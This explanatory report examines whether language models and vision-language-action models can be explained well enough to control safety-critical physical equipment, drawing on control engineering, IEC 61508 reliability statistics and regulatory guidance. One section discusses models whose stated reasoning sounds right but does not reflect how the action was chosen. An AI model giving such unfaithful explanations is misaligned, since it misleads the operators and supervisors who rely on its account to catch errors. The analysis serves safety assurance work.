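# Explaining large language models well enough to let them control safety-sensitive physical systems

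## Language models in physical control systems, and what it means to explain one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers now connect LLMs to cyber-physical systems, in which software monitors and controls physical equipment such as cars, robots and water plants. Some of these models only advise a person, some plan the work, and some directly control the equipment's movements. A model's explainability is how well people can find out why it produced a particular output. When that output can move a vehicle or open a valve, explainability matters in deciding whether to approve the connection.

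### Control loops and the levels of a plant

Automatic control is much older than language models, and its basic unit is the control loop. In home heating, for example, a sensor measures the room at 18 °C. The controller, here a thermostat, compares that reading with the set point of 20 °C and opens the gas valve, which is the actuator. As the room warms, the sensor's reading rises and the thermostat closes the valve. If someone opens a window, the reading falls and the thermostat opens the valve again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this response to disturbances in its definition.

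NIST distinguishes this closed loop from open-loop and manual control in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run industrial and infrastructure equipment. An open loop follows established settings regardless of the output, while in manual mode people do all the controlling. Loops can also be nested, so that one determines the set point of another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

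A language model usually forms the outer loop of a nested control system. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of the control literature, describes the model as a slow supervisor that picks goals, limits or set points every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller pursues them at millisecond rates. In the heating example, a language model might read the message "we are away until Sunday" and lower the set point to 12 °C, while the thermostat continues to control the valve.

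Engineers in factories and utilities commonly sort equipment into levels using the Purdue model. The table is based on CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
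| 1: Local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, the small computers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control-room systems and operator displays for one line or process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
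| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Ordinary business computing | LLMs and AI agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

According to CISA guidance, LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models work at levels 0 to 3. CISA urges caution with any AI system that directly influences control. When an output takes effect at a lower level, there are fewer people and devices between it and the equipment.

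### How a language model produces output

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a small program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

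*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the text "refund order please" using a vocabulary of only four tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The model scores them 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens, where *z* is the score and *T* is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At *T* = 1, the probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 percent. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9 percent, while raising *T* to 2 lowers it to 45.3 percent and increases the probability of denial to 7.9 percent.

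A decoder that samples from these probabilities at *T* = 1 will deny about one in fifty such requests, even though the requests are identical. Where software turns the token into an action, the action and its consequences differ too.

Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation, since the decoder then always takes the token with the highest score. In practice some of it remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Of the 1,000 responses, all were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

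The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and the software chooses that order partly by how many requests it is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a difference in the last digit can decide between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Other users' traffic can therefore change an answer. Fixing the order of additions prevents this but slows the model. With software that does this, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

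Fixing a model's random draws makes its output repeatable only if its surroundings also stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it does not fix the contents of a live database or the time on a clock, and the same is true of a sensor reading. Repeatability also does not explain the output. If a model issues the same wrong command 1,000 times out of 1,000, the engineer still has to find out why.

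### From images and text to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a language model but takes in images as well as text and outputs movements or trajectories. *ActionCache* (2026) sorts VLAs into two classes. Models in the first class divide movements into discrete steps, give each step a token and predict those tokens in sequence, as an LLM predicts words. Those in the second add a separate network, called the action head, which generates a sequence of continuous positions all at once.

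*ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with 552 billion parameters, belongs to the second class and uses a method called flow matching. In training, the software blends a demonstrated movement *A* with random noise *ε* as (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, with *τ* between 0 and 1. The action head learns the direction *A* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the movement. In use, the head starts from fresh noise and takes four steps along the learned direction, given the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current state, to produce a "chunk" of numerical commands. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), which applies flow matching to surgical robots, notes that the starting noise fully determines the chunk when everything else is fixed. Different starting noise can therefore give a different movement for the same scene and instruction.

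Chunks save time, because one pass through a large, slow model yields many commands, and they also make the motion smoother. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), robots typically execute them open loop. On one robot benchmark, *ScaleVLA* predicts sixteen steps and executes eight before it plans again, so if a cup slides away during the first step, the next seven commands don't change.

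Some VLAs also write text before they act. This stated reasoning, or chain of thought, describes the scene and gives a reason for the coming movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the model first generates text from what it observes, then generates an action from both the text and the observation. Because the second step also receives the images, information from them can affect the action without passing through the text.

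### Why nobody can read a model as they read a program

A thermostat's program can fit on one line that opens the valve below 19.5 °C and closes it above 20.5 °C. An engineer who has read that line knows what the thermostat will do at any temperature, including ones nobody has tried. Programs for industrial controllers are far longer, but their variables stand for named quantities, such as the level in a tank, and an engineer can follow a rule from its condition to its command.

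The main obstacle to explaining an LLM is that nobody wrote its parameters to stand for anything in particular. They are numbers that training adjusted until the model's predictions improved. Secrecy is a lesser obstacle, since anyone who has the file of an open model can print every parameter.

In the refund example from Hydari and Iqbal, the last layer has eight weights and four offsets, and it receives two numbers that earlier layers computed from the prompt. When those numbers are 1.0 and 0.5, looking up the order gets the top score. When they are −1.0 and 0, the scores are −2.0, −0.9, −0.5 and 1.0, so the model denies the request. Knowing all twelve weights and offsets is not enough to predict which will happen, because that also depends on which prompts lead to which pair of numbers. The earlier layers determine this, and each of those layers depends in turn on the one before it. A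 real model has many layers and far more than two numbers at each position. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the opacity of LLMs to this layering and to the large number of dimensions in which the models encode information.

Engineers cannot make up for this by testing every input. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. An engineer can test a sample of inputs, but then needs a further argument that the results will hold for the rest.

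### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

Writers on the subject use "explainability" and "interpretability" loosely. Palikhe and colleagues, for instance, use "explainability" to cover both a model's internal logic and its outputs, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that many people treat the two terms as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful when making decisions about equipment.

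In CISA's usage, explainability concerns why an AI system made a specific decision. Transparency concerns how the whole system was developed and how it operates. Mechanistic interpretability means understanding the computation inside the model.

Suppose a car brakes hard at a junction. Explainability concerns why it braked there and then. Transparency would let an inspector find out which data the model was trained on, which version was running, which tests it had passed and which other components sit between it and the brakes. An interpretability researcher would look for the internal quantities that responded to the camera image and try to trace them through to the trajectory. A manufacturer could open all its records and still not know why the car braked. The researcher might find a quantity that rises whenever a pedestrian is in view, without having shown that it affected this stop.

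Atakishiyev and colleagues also formally define a local explanation, which explains a single output. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the explanation is a simpler function *g* that gives nearly the same answers as *f* for inputs close to *x*. The method chooses *g* to minimise its mismatch with *f* on those inputs plus a penalty for complexity. Because *g* is designed to approximate *f* only near *x*, an explanation of one braking manoeuvre on a dry road may be of no use on a wet one.

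### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with a car's model that writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" just before it outputs a trajectory. They take this sentence to imply that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing.

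An experimenter can test each promise. If the written reason contributes to the car's behavior, changing it to say that the crossing is clear, while leaving the camera images alone, should make the car slow less. If the pedestrian is a cause, erasing the pedestrian from the images should change both the written reason and the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues use a similar example, in which a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its path. Removing the tree from the image should make the car drive straight on.

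The sentence would be a false explanation of the braking if the car slowed because the vehicle ahead had slowed, or because cars in the training data nearly always slow at that kind of crossing. There may well still be a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and braking may be right. A passenger who reads the sentence and feels the car slow can't tell which of these reasons caused it.

One of the two promises can also hold while the other fails. Seeing the pedestrian might separately cause the sentence and the braking, so the sentence names the true cause but has no effect on the car. This matters to anyone who hopes to steer or stop the car by checking or correcting what it writes. A single test is also not conclusive. If the car still slows after the pedestrian is removed, it may be slowing for a red light, and the tester has to rule that out before calling the explanation false.

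Agreement between a model's words and its actions does not show that the words explain the actions. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can write text in which every step fits the scene and the action, yet compute the action by a route that bypasses the text. They also distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action, from functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance whether or not it is faithful. Manalu and colleagues used interventions to test four driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) and found a weak link between reasoning and behaviour.

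### Functional safety, SIL and the safety case

Functional safety is the discipline of keeping the risk of physical harm from a control system's failures acceptably low. CISA takes the term from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. On a boiler, shutting off the gas when the water overheats is a safety function, while the thermostat's everyday control of room temperature is not.

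IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. SIL 4 is the strictest. The level applies to the function, so a designer who wanted to replace the cut-out with a language model would have to show that the model fails dangerously no more often than that level allows.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the use changes, the argument has to change too. For example, a safety case for a model that suggests set points to an operator does not cover the same model once it sends them directly to the controller.

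## Why an output nobody can explain is hard to approve for physical control

Before a controller goes into service, someone has to accept responsibility for the risk. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises a principle from the UK's nuclear safety rules: that person should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision. He adds that collecting evidence is not the same as understanding. Ordinary software is often not understood this well, and language models are understood even less. This affects four tasks that rely on explanations in safety engineering: tracing each behaviour to a requirement, predicting how the system fails, letting a supervisor judge a command in time, and finding the cause of an accident.

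### What explanations do in safety engineering

Aviation has some of the strictest rules on tracing. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly, since it may do something nobody asked for. For a conventional boiler controller, an engineer can point to the line that shuts the gas valve at 90 °C, the requirement behind it and the test that exercises it.

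Nobody can trace a neural network's parameters to individual requirements. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that the traceability objectives are "not achievable for an ML model". Test coverage is not a useful check either. Testers of ordinary software record which statements and branches their tests have run, because a branch that no test reached may hide unintended behaviour. But a network's code is a simple series of arithmetic operations, nearly all of which run on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input achieved 100 percent coverage. Coverage doesn't account for the parameters, which determine the network's behaviour.

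An engineer can still link a requirement to training data and test cases. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), these links show that single examples work, but not that the requirement holds in general. Zietsman proposes applying aviation's rules to a language model's prompt, since it is a fixed text that reviewers can check for gaps. They might notice that the prompt never tells the model what to refuse, but they could not tell from the prompt whether the model will obey it.

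Aviation requires full tracing only for some software. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure has no effect on safety. At Level D, the objectives for detailed requirements no longer apply. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a neural network can meet all the remaining objectives if its developers train it beforehand and then freeze it.

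The second job is predicting failure. An engineer can work out that if a thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 °C, the valve will stay open and the room will overheat, so the heater needs a separate cut-out. Larger programs are harder to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a beam fails under too much load. A designer can protect against overload by making the beam thicker, but there is no obvious equivalent way to add a safety margin to software.

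*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. A developer can at least search conventional code for the hidden dependency, but a language model has no such code to search, and testers find most dependencies only by happening on an input that reveals them.

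Operators need explanations while the system is running. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes this use of explanations from giving the certifying authority confidence. An operator who sees a thermostat open a valve can tell why by comparing the temperature reading with the set point. A language model may give a reason for its output, but that reason may be plausible without being the real one.

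The operator may also have information that the model lacks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. In a plant, an operator who knows that a pump is under repair cannot tell whether the model's proposed set point already allows for it. The operator might then count the repair twice by adjusting the set point, or fail to account for it by leaving the set point alone.

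After an accident with a conventional controller, investigators can replay the logged inputs through the program, find the faulty line and check what else depends on it. Replaying a language model's inputs may reproduce the wrong command without showing its cause. CISA warns that a lack of explainability makes an AI system's errors hard to diagnose and correct, with longer recovery times among the effects. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a framework for Britain's health service, uses explanation methods to help investigators tell data errors from bias or an unstable model, but treats the results as supporting evidence rather than proof. Repair is also difficult, because retraining a model to remove one error can change other behaviours, and nobody can list which ones will change.

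### How much failure-free running can prove

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, writes that the foundation of assurance for generative AI "is statistical rather than formal". If nobody can trace a model's behaviour or predict its failures, the main evidence left is a record of how often it has failed.

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of running for *T* hours without one is then exp(−*λT*). This falls to 5 percent when *λT* is about 3, so after *T* failure-free hours the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of at most about one failure per 333 hours.

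Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the hours needed for the limits IEC 61508 sets on continuously operating safety functions. The calendar times below are based on every unit running day and night.

| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | One unit | 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days |
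| 1 in 10 million (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent raises the factor from 3 to 4.6. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the 95 percent factor to about 4.7, so the SIL 3 test would need about 47 million hours. For a function that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shut-off, the test counts demands instead of hours, and 3,000 successes in a row support a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. An independent safety filter can meet part of the requirement, which reduces what must be demonstrated for the model.

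Safety engineers have long known about these limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *T* hours without failure should give even odds that the next *T* hours will also be free of failures. Claiming much more than that requires other grounds for confidence. In their example, an engineer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must have believed roughly that figure before the test began.

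Knowledge of the design is an obvious source for such a belief. Ladkin and Littlewood write that assessors usually need to know the software's internal architecture and how well it meets its requirements, though this knowledge is rarely enough on its own either. When a system is opaque, the assessor has less design evidence and has to make up for it with testing.

Updates make the count harder to finish. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is another long run without failure. Even with a thousand units, the SIL 3 count takes 3.4 years, so a supplier that releases a new model every year never completes it. Zietsman describes aviation rules for software tools that let an applicant analyse a change and keep the earlier results it does not affect. With a retrained language model, the applicant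 has little basis for identifying those results.

Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "Not merely similar; but identical." For example, a program may have a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If the old users never entered that combination and the new ones occasionally do, the program will fail in a way that its clean record gave no reason to expect. Similarly, a thousand cars in one city can accumulate hours quickly over a summer without encountering snow, and a model that reads operators' messages will receive sentences that nobody has written before. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore requires evidence that the statistical theory applies to a system's tests, separate from the fact that the system passed them.

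Simulation can shorten testing when decisions are slow. A model that revises a set point once an hour makes 30 million decisions in 30 million hours. If a simulator can present each decision and record the answer in one second, a single copy can finish them all in 347 days, and a hundred copies in three and a half days. Butler and Finelli recognised that fast testing could help with slow systems, but it was no use for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

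Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their twenty-year retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing makes very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt is then about the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer was right. For the model that adjusts set points, the simulator would have to reproduce the plant's faults and odd requests in realistic proportions, and the oracle would have to recognise every dangerous set point among 30 million. For slow supervisory work, these requirements are likely to be bigger obstacles than the number of test hours.

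### Whether anyone needs the explanation

Medicine offers a strong argument against demanding explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Patients took both because experience and trials showed that they helped. Doctors have also done harm by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

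The same argument applies to the people who run plants. Employers judge control-room operators by their training, examinations and record of good work, without inspecting how their brains reach decisions, and an operator's own account of a decision may be a rationalisation. If an opaque model would cause fewer accidents than the operator does, rejecting it for its opacity means accepting the extra accidents. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human error in surgery is common enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Holders of this view would still confine each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with current practice and keep checking it in service.

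Approval based on trials rather than explanation works best where failures are common enough to count. A drug trial can measure a benefit or side effect that occurs in a few percent of patients, and the drug stays the same for every patient. A SIL 3 safety function must fail so rarely that a trial of that size could not measure its failure rate, and the model that performs the function may change every few months.

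An accurate model can also be unsafe when its predictions are used to choose actions. In a well-known case, a neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using it to send them home could have killed them. A plant's records can mislead a model in the same way. If operators have always vented a tank in time, the logs will show high pressure followed by no accident, and a model trained on them may treat high pressure as harmless. More tests on the same logs would not reveal the mistake. A simulation in which the model controlled the vent might reveal it, and an engineer who could read the model's rule might see it sooner.

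Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should use models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the user does not know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong. An engineer looking for a fault must then check both the black box and the explanation.

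She also disputes that understandable models are less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were small ones with meaningful inputs.

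Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables of cable ages and inspection results. If a plant needs a set point calculated from ten sensor readings, her argument applies directly, and the engineer should try a small readable model before a language model. Her argument is weaker for free text or an unfamiliar street scene, where nobody has an equally capable model that people can read in full. She accepts that some task might need a complete black box, although she had not encountered one.

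Rudin has the better case on tracing behaviour to requirements. For functions above Level D, the approver must establish, among other things, that the model lacks unwanted behaviour, and a high score does not show this. Good measurements can be enough to predict failure if one failure in 1,000 demands is tolerable and conditions are stable. If failures must be much rarer, or the system will face conditions that the tests did not include, the approver needs some understanding of the system.

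A supervisor can do without an explanation if trials show that people who follow the model do better than people who overrule it, or if there is no time to read one. If the safety case relies on the supervisor to catch the model's mistakes, accuracy alone is not enough, and a plausible but false explanation may be worse than none. After an accident, an operator can withdraw an opaque model, just as a regulator can withdraw a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. But to repair the model and return it to service, the operator needs to know what caused the accident, so Rudin's objection to opaque models holds in that case.

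### Defects that explanation would not cure

Some objections to using language models for control have little to do with opacity. One way to identify them is to ask whether the problem would remain if every command came with a complete and faithful explanation.

An unreliable output would be hard to approve even if someone could explain it. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that an LLM produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, while a control task requires output that meets physical and safety conditions. A model might propose pumping water into a full tank, and a perfect explanation of the proposal would not prevent an overflow. For movements, these conditions have to hold along the whole path, because a robot arm can end in the right place and still knock over a shelf on the way.

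Delay would also remain a problem even if an LLM's outputs could be explained well, because a correct command to brake is useless after the collision. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), which considers LLMs alongside software that monitors autonomous systems as they run, notes that queries to the model may take longer than the time available and that smaller models may have to take over.

Randomness and opacity are different problems, though both make a model harder to test in the usual ways. A research plan from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that current practice relies on low-level tracing and repeatable testing, and that this is not feasible for many AI technologies. Making a model repeatable does not make its parameters easier to trace. An engineer could also understand exactly how a model arrives at its probabilities and still not know which token the next draw will pick.

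CISA likewise lists lack of explainability separately from poor data and from drift, the loss of accuracy as a plant changes. A supplier that offers better explanations therefore answers only one of these objections. Better explanations also don't help when a model is too slow to control a valve, because the plant then needs a faster controller.

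## What regulators and safety standards allow and ask for

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies, including CISA, from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published the most direct official advice on language models in industrial plants. They wrote in this voluntary guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Functional safety standards, sector regulators and EU law set other conditions, and they differ on whether anyone must receive an explanation.

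### Guidance for industrial plants

The agencies give this advice because AI may not be dependable enough to take critical decisions alone, and because it can produce plausible but false answers that mislead operators. They list lack of explainability as a separate risk, and it also makes a system hard to audit. A long record of correct answers would weaken the reliability argument against a model, but an auditor still could not reconstruct its decisions.

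The guidance always uses "safety" to mean functional safety, so it advises against using a language model as a boiler's overheating cut-out, but not against all control. For a model that adjusts a set point, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation. An owner who connects an LLM to a control room goes beyond the business-level use the agencies describe as typical, but doesn't break any of their rules.

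The agencies tell owners to explore interpretable models and tools "where possible", and suggest that operators request outputs that document how the AI reached its decision. But they call it an "open question" whether explanation tools are adequate for OT. That doubt is especially relevant to the requested documentation, because an LLM that has to document its decision will write a plausible account whether or not it reflects how the model reached the decision.

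Their requests for other evidence are more concrete. Owners should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. They should test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, before using it in the live plant. They should also know the states in which the AI fails, and how its false alarm rate compares with the rate of real events. If a generator develops a fault on one day in 1,000 and the model wrongly raises an alarm on 1 percent of healthy days, operators will see about ten false alarms for each real fault.

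The agencies want contracts to require suppliers to say where their products contain AI, tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. An owner can insist on all three without understanding the model.

The guidance imposes no requirements, but existing legal duties still apply. The agencies warn that these may include producing an audit trail of AI decisions, which is difficult. They add that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology (OT).

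The most closely related later guidance is NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six of the nine agencies wrote. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. It covers the security of AI agents, including risks from their behaviour and from the components around them. It is a companion to the OT guidance and does not replace it.

### AI in functional safety standards

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its software requirements assume that engineers write the program. The standard lists artificial intelligence as a design technique for correcting faults, but recommends against using it that way at SIL 2 and above. It therefore gives little guidance to a supplier who wants to put a neural network into a safety function.

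*Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, usually called TR 5469, is an attempt to fill the gap. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued it in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

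The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knew of suitable methods for Class III when the report came out. A second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does. The boiler examples below illustrate the definitions.

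| Usage level | Role of the AI | Boiler example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | Decides when to shut off the gas |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | Diagnoses faults in the cut-out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes the cut-out's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision possible | Drafts test cases for an engineer |
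| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Sets the water temperature, and so affects how often the cut-out must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated from it, with no effect on it | Writes the monthly energy report |

At Level D, existing ways of reducing risk suffice for any class of AI. At every other level, the AI must have finished learning before it enters service, Class II AI must meet additional requirements, and Class III AI has no accepted route.

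TR 5469 suggests that deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, while the software libraries that run them can belong to Class I. It does not assign language models to a class. A supplier may therefore hold a valid certificate for the software that runs a model, but the certificate will not cover the model's behaviour. According to the annex on IEC 61508, coding standards work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model, and formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. Stress testing, failure analysis and black-box testing still apply.

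Level C matters most to anyone planning to let a language model choose set points. Suppose that the boiler's cut-out fails once in 1,000 demands. If ordinary control lets the water overheat once a year, the boiler will overheat unchecked about once in 1,000 years. If a language model causes overheating once a month, the interval falls to about 83 years, even though the cut-out is unchanged. A designer who cannot justify the model at Level C can try to bring it within Level D, for instance by adding a fixed limiter that rejects high temperature settings. The designer then has to show that the limiter prevents any effect on the cut-out.

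TR 5469 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people understand. Those people may be developers, first responders or even bystanders. An assessor should consider whether the explanation is correct, complete and reproducible, because a system can give a clear and coherent account that is inaccurate. In the report's example of what can happen without an explanation, a driver who is unaware of black ice cannot see why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

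The report does not make explanation a condition of use. It says that enforcing a sufficient explanation for every Class II system is currently impractical, and recommends a documented evaluation of the model's interpretability, in proportion to the risk. Heat maps that show which internal parts contributed to a decision may help with verification, but they do not justify a claim of safe behaviour, because something unexplained in another layer can invalidate the explanation. If an engineer extracts a rule from a model, the report suggests writing it as conventional software.

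Other evidence can therefore take the place of an explanation. TR 5469 describes non-AI back-up functions, supervisors that keep outputs within safe limits, and statistical evaluation against a target failure rate. Statistical evaluation depends on test data that resemble the data the system receives in service. Ladkin and Littlewood set the same condition for using failure-free running as evidence.

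A third edition of IEC 61508 will turn part of this classification into a standard. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of its first part, which national committees voted on between February and May 2025. According to the draft scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software when combined with additional requirements from a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not mention Class III software. A note adds that safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The SIL in an offer of "a language model on SIL 3 hardware" is therefore that of the computer, not of the model.

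IEC registered the final text of the hardware part on 29 May 2026 and of the software part on 1 June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. TS 22440 is less advanced. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, the first part of TS 22440 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool. The third part, a set of worked examples, was still an ISO/IEC committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who claims today to meet the Class II route is relying on drafts and should say which ones.

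### Road vehicles, aviation and nuclear power

For cars, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and manufacturers use it voluntarily. It supplements the existing road-vehicle safety standards and centres on an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI's errors do not create unreasonable risk. An explanation of the model can support that argument, alongside test results and limits on where the car may drive.

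UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 and binding in the countries that apply it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control. The manufacturer must satisfy the approval authority through documents, an audit and tests. The car must record events such as the system's activation and its requests for the driver to take over. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they do not give the reason for a manoeuvre. A broader draft regulation on automated driving systems, which went to governments for a vote in 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. An approval authority can therefore accept a driving model whose individual decisions nobody can explain, if it finds the other evidence convincing.

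European aviation guidance covers explanation much more fully. In March 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper sets separate objectives for two groups that need explanations. Developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to understand how the application behaves, both before approval and after an incident. Pilots, controllers and other users need understandable, relevant and timely information during operation. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team.

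EASA's concept paper also anticipates that applicants may be unable to explain the "black box" well enough. They can then reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as supervising the AI's output with a conventional monitor. This guidance comes closer than most texts to specifying how much extra protection can make up for limited explanation, although EASA leaves the amount to be settled case by case. Applicants can use the guidance while formal rules develop.

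The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods of approval. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. Applicants cannot get approval by complying with the roadmap, and must still meet the aviation rules on tracing and testing that fit neural networks poorly.

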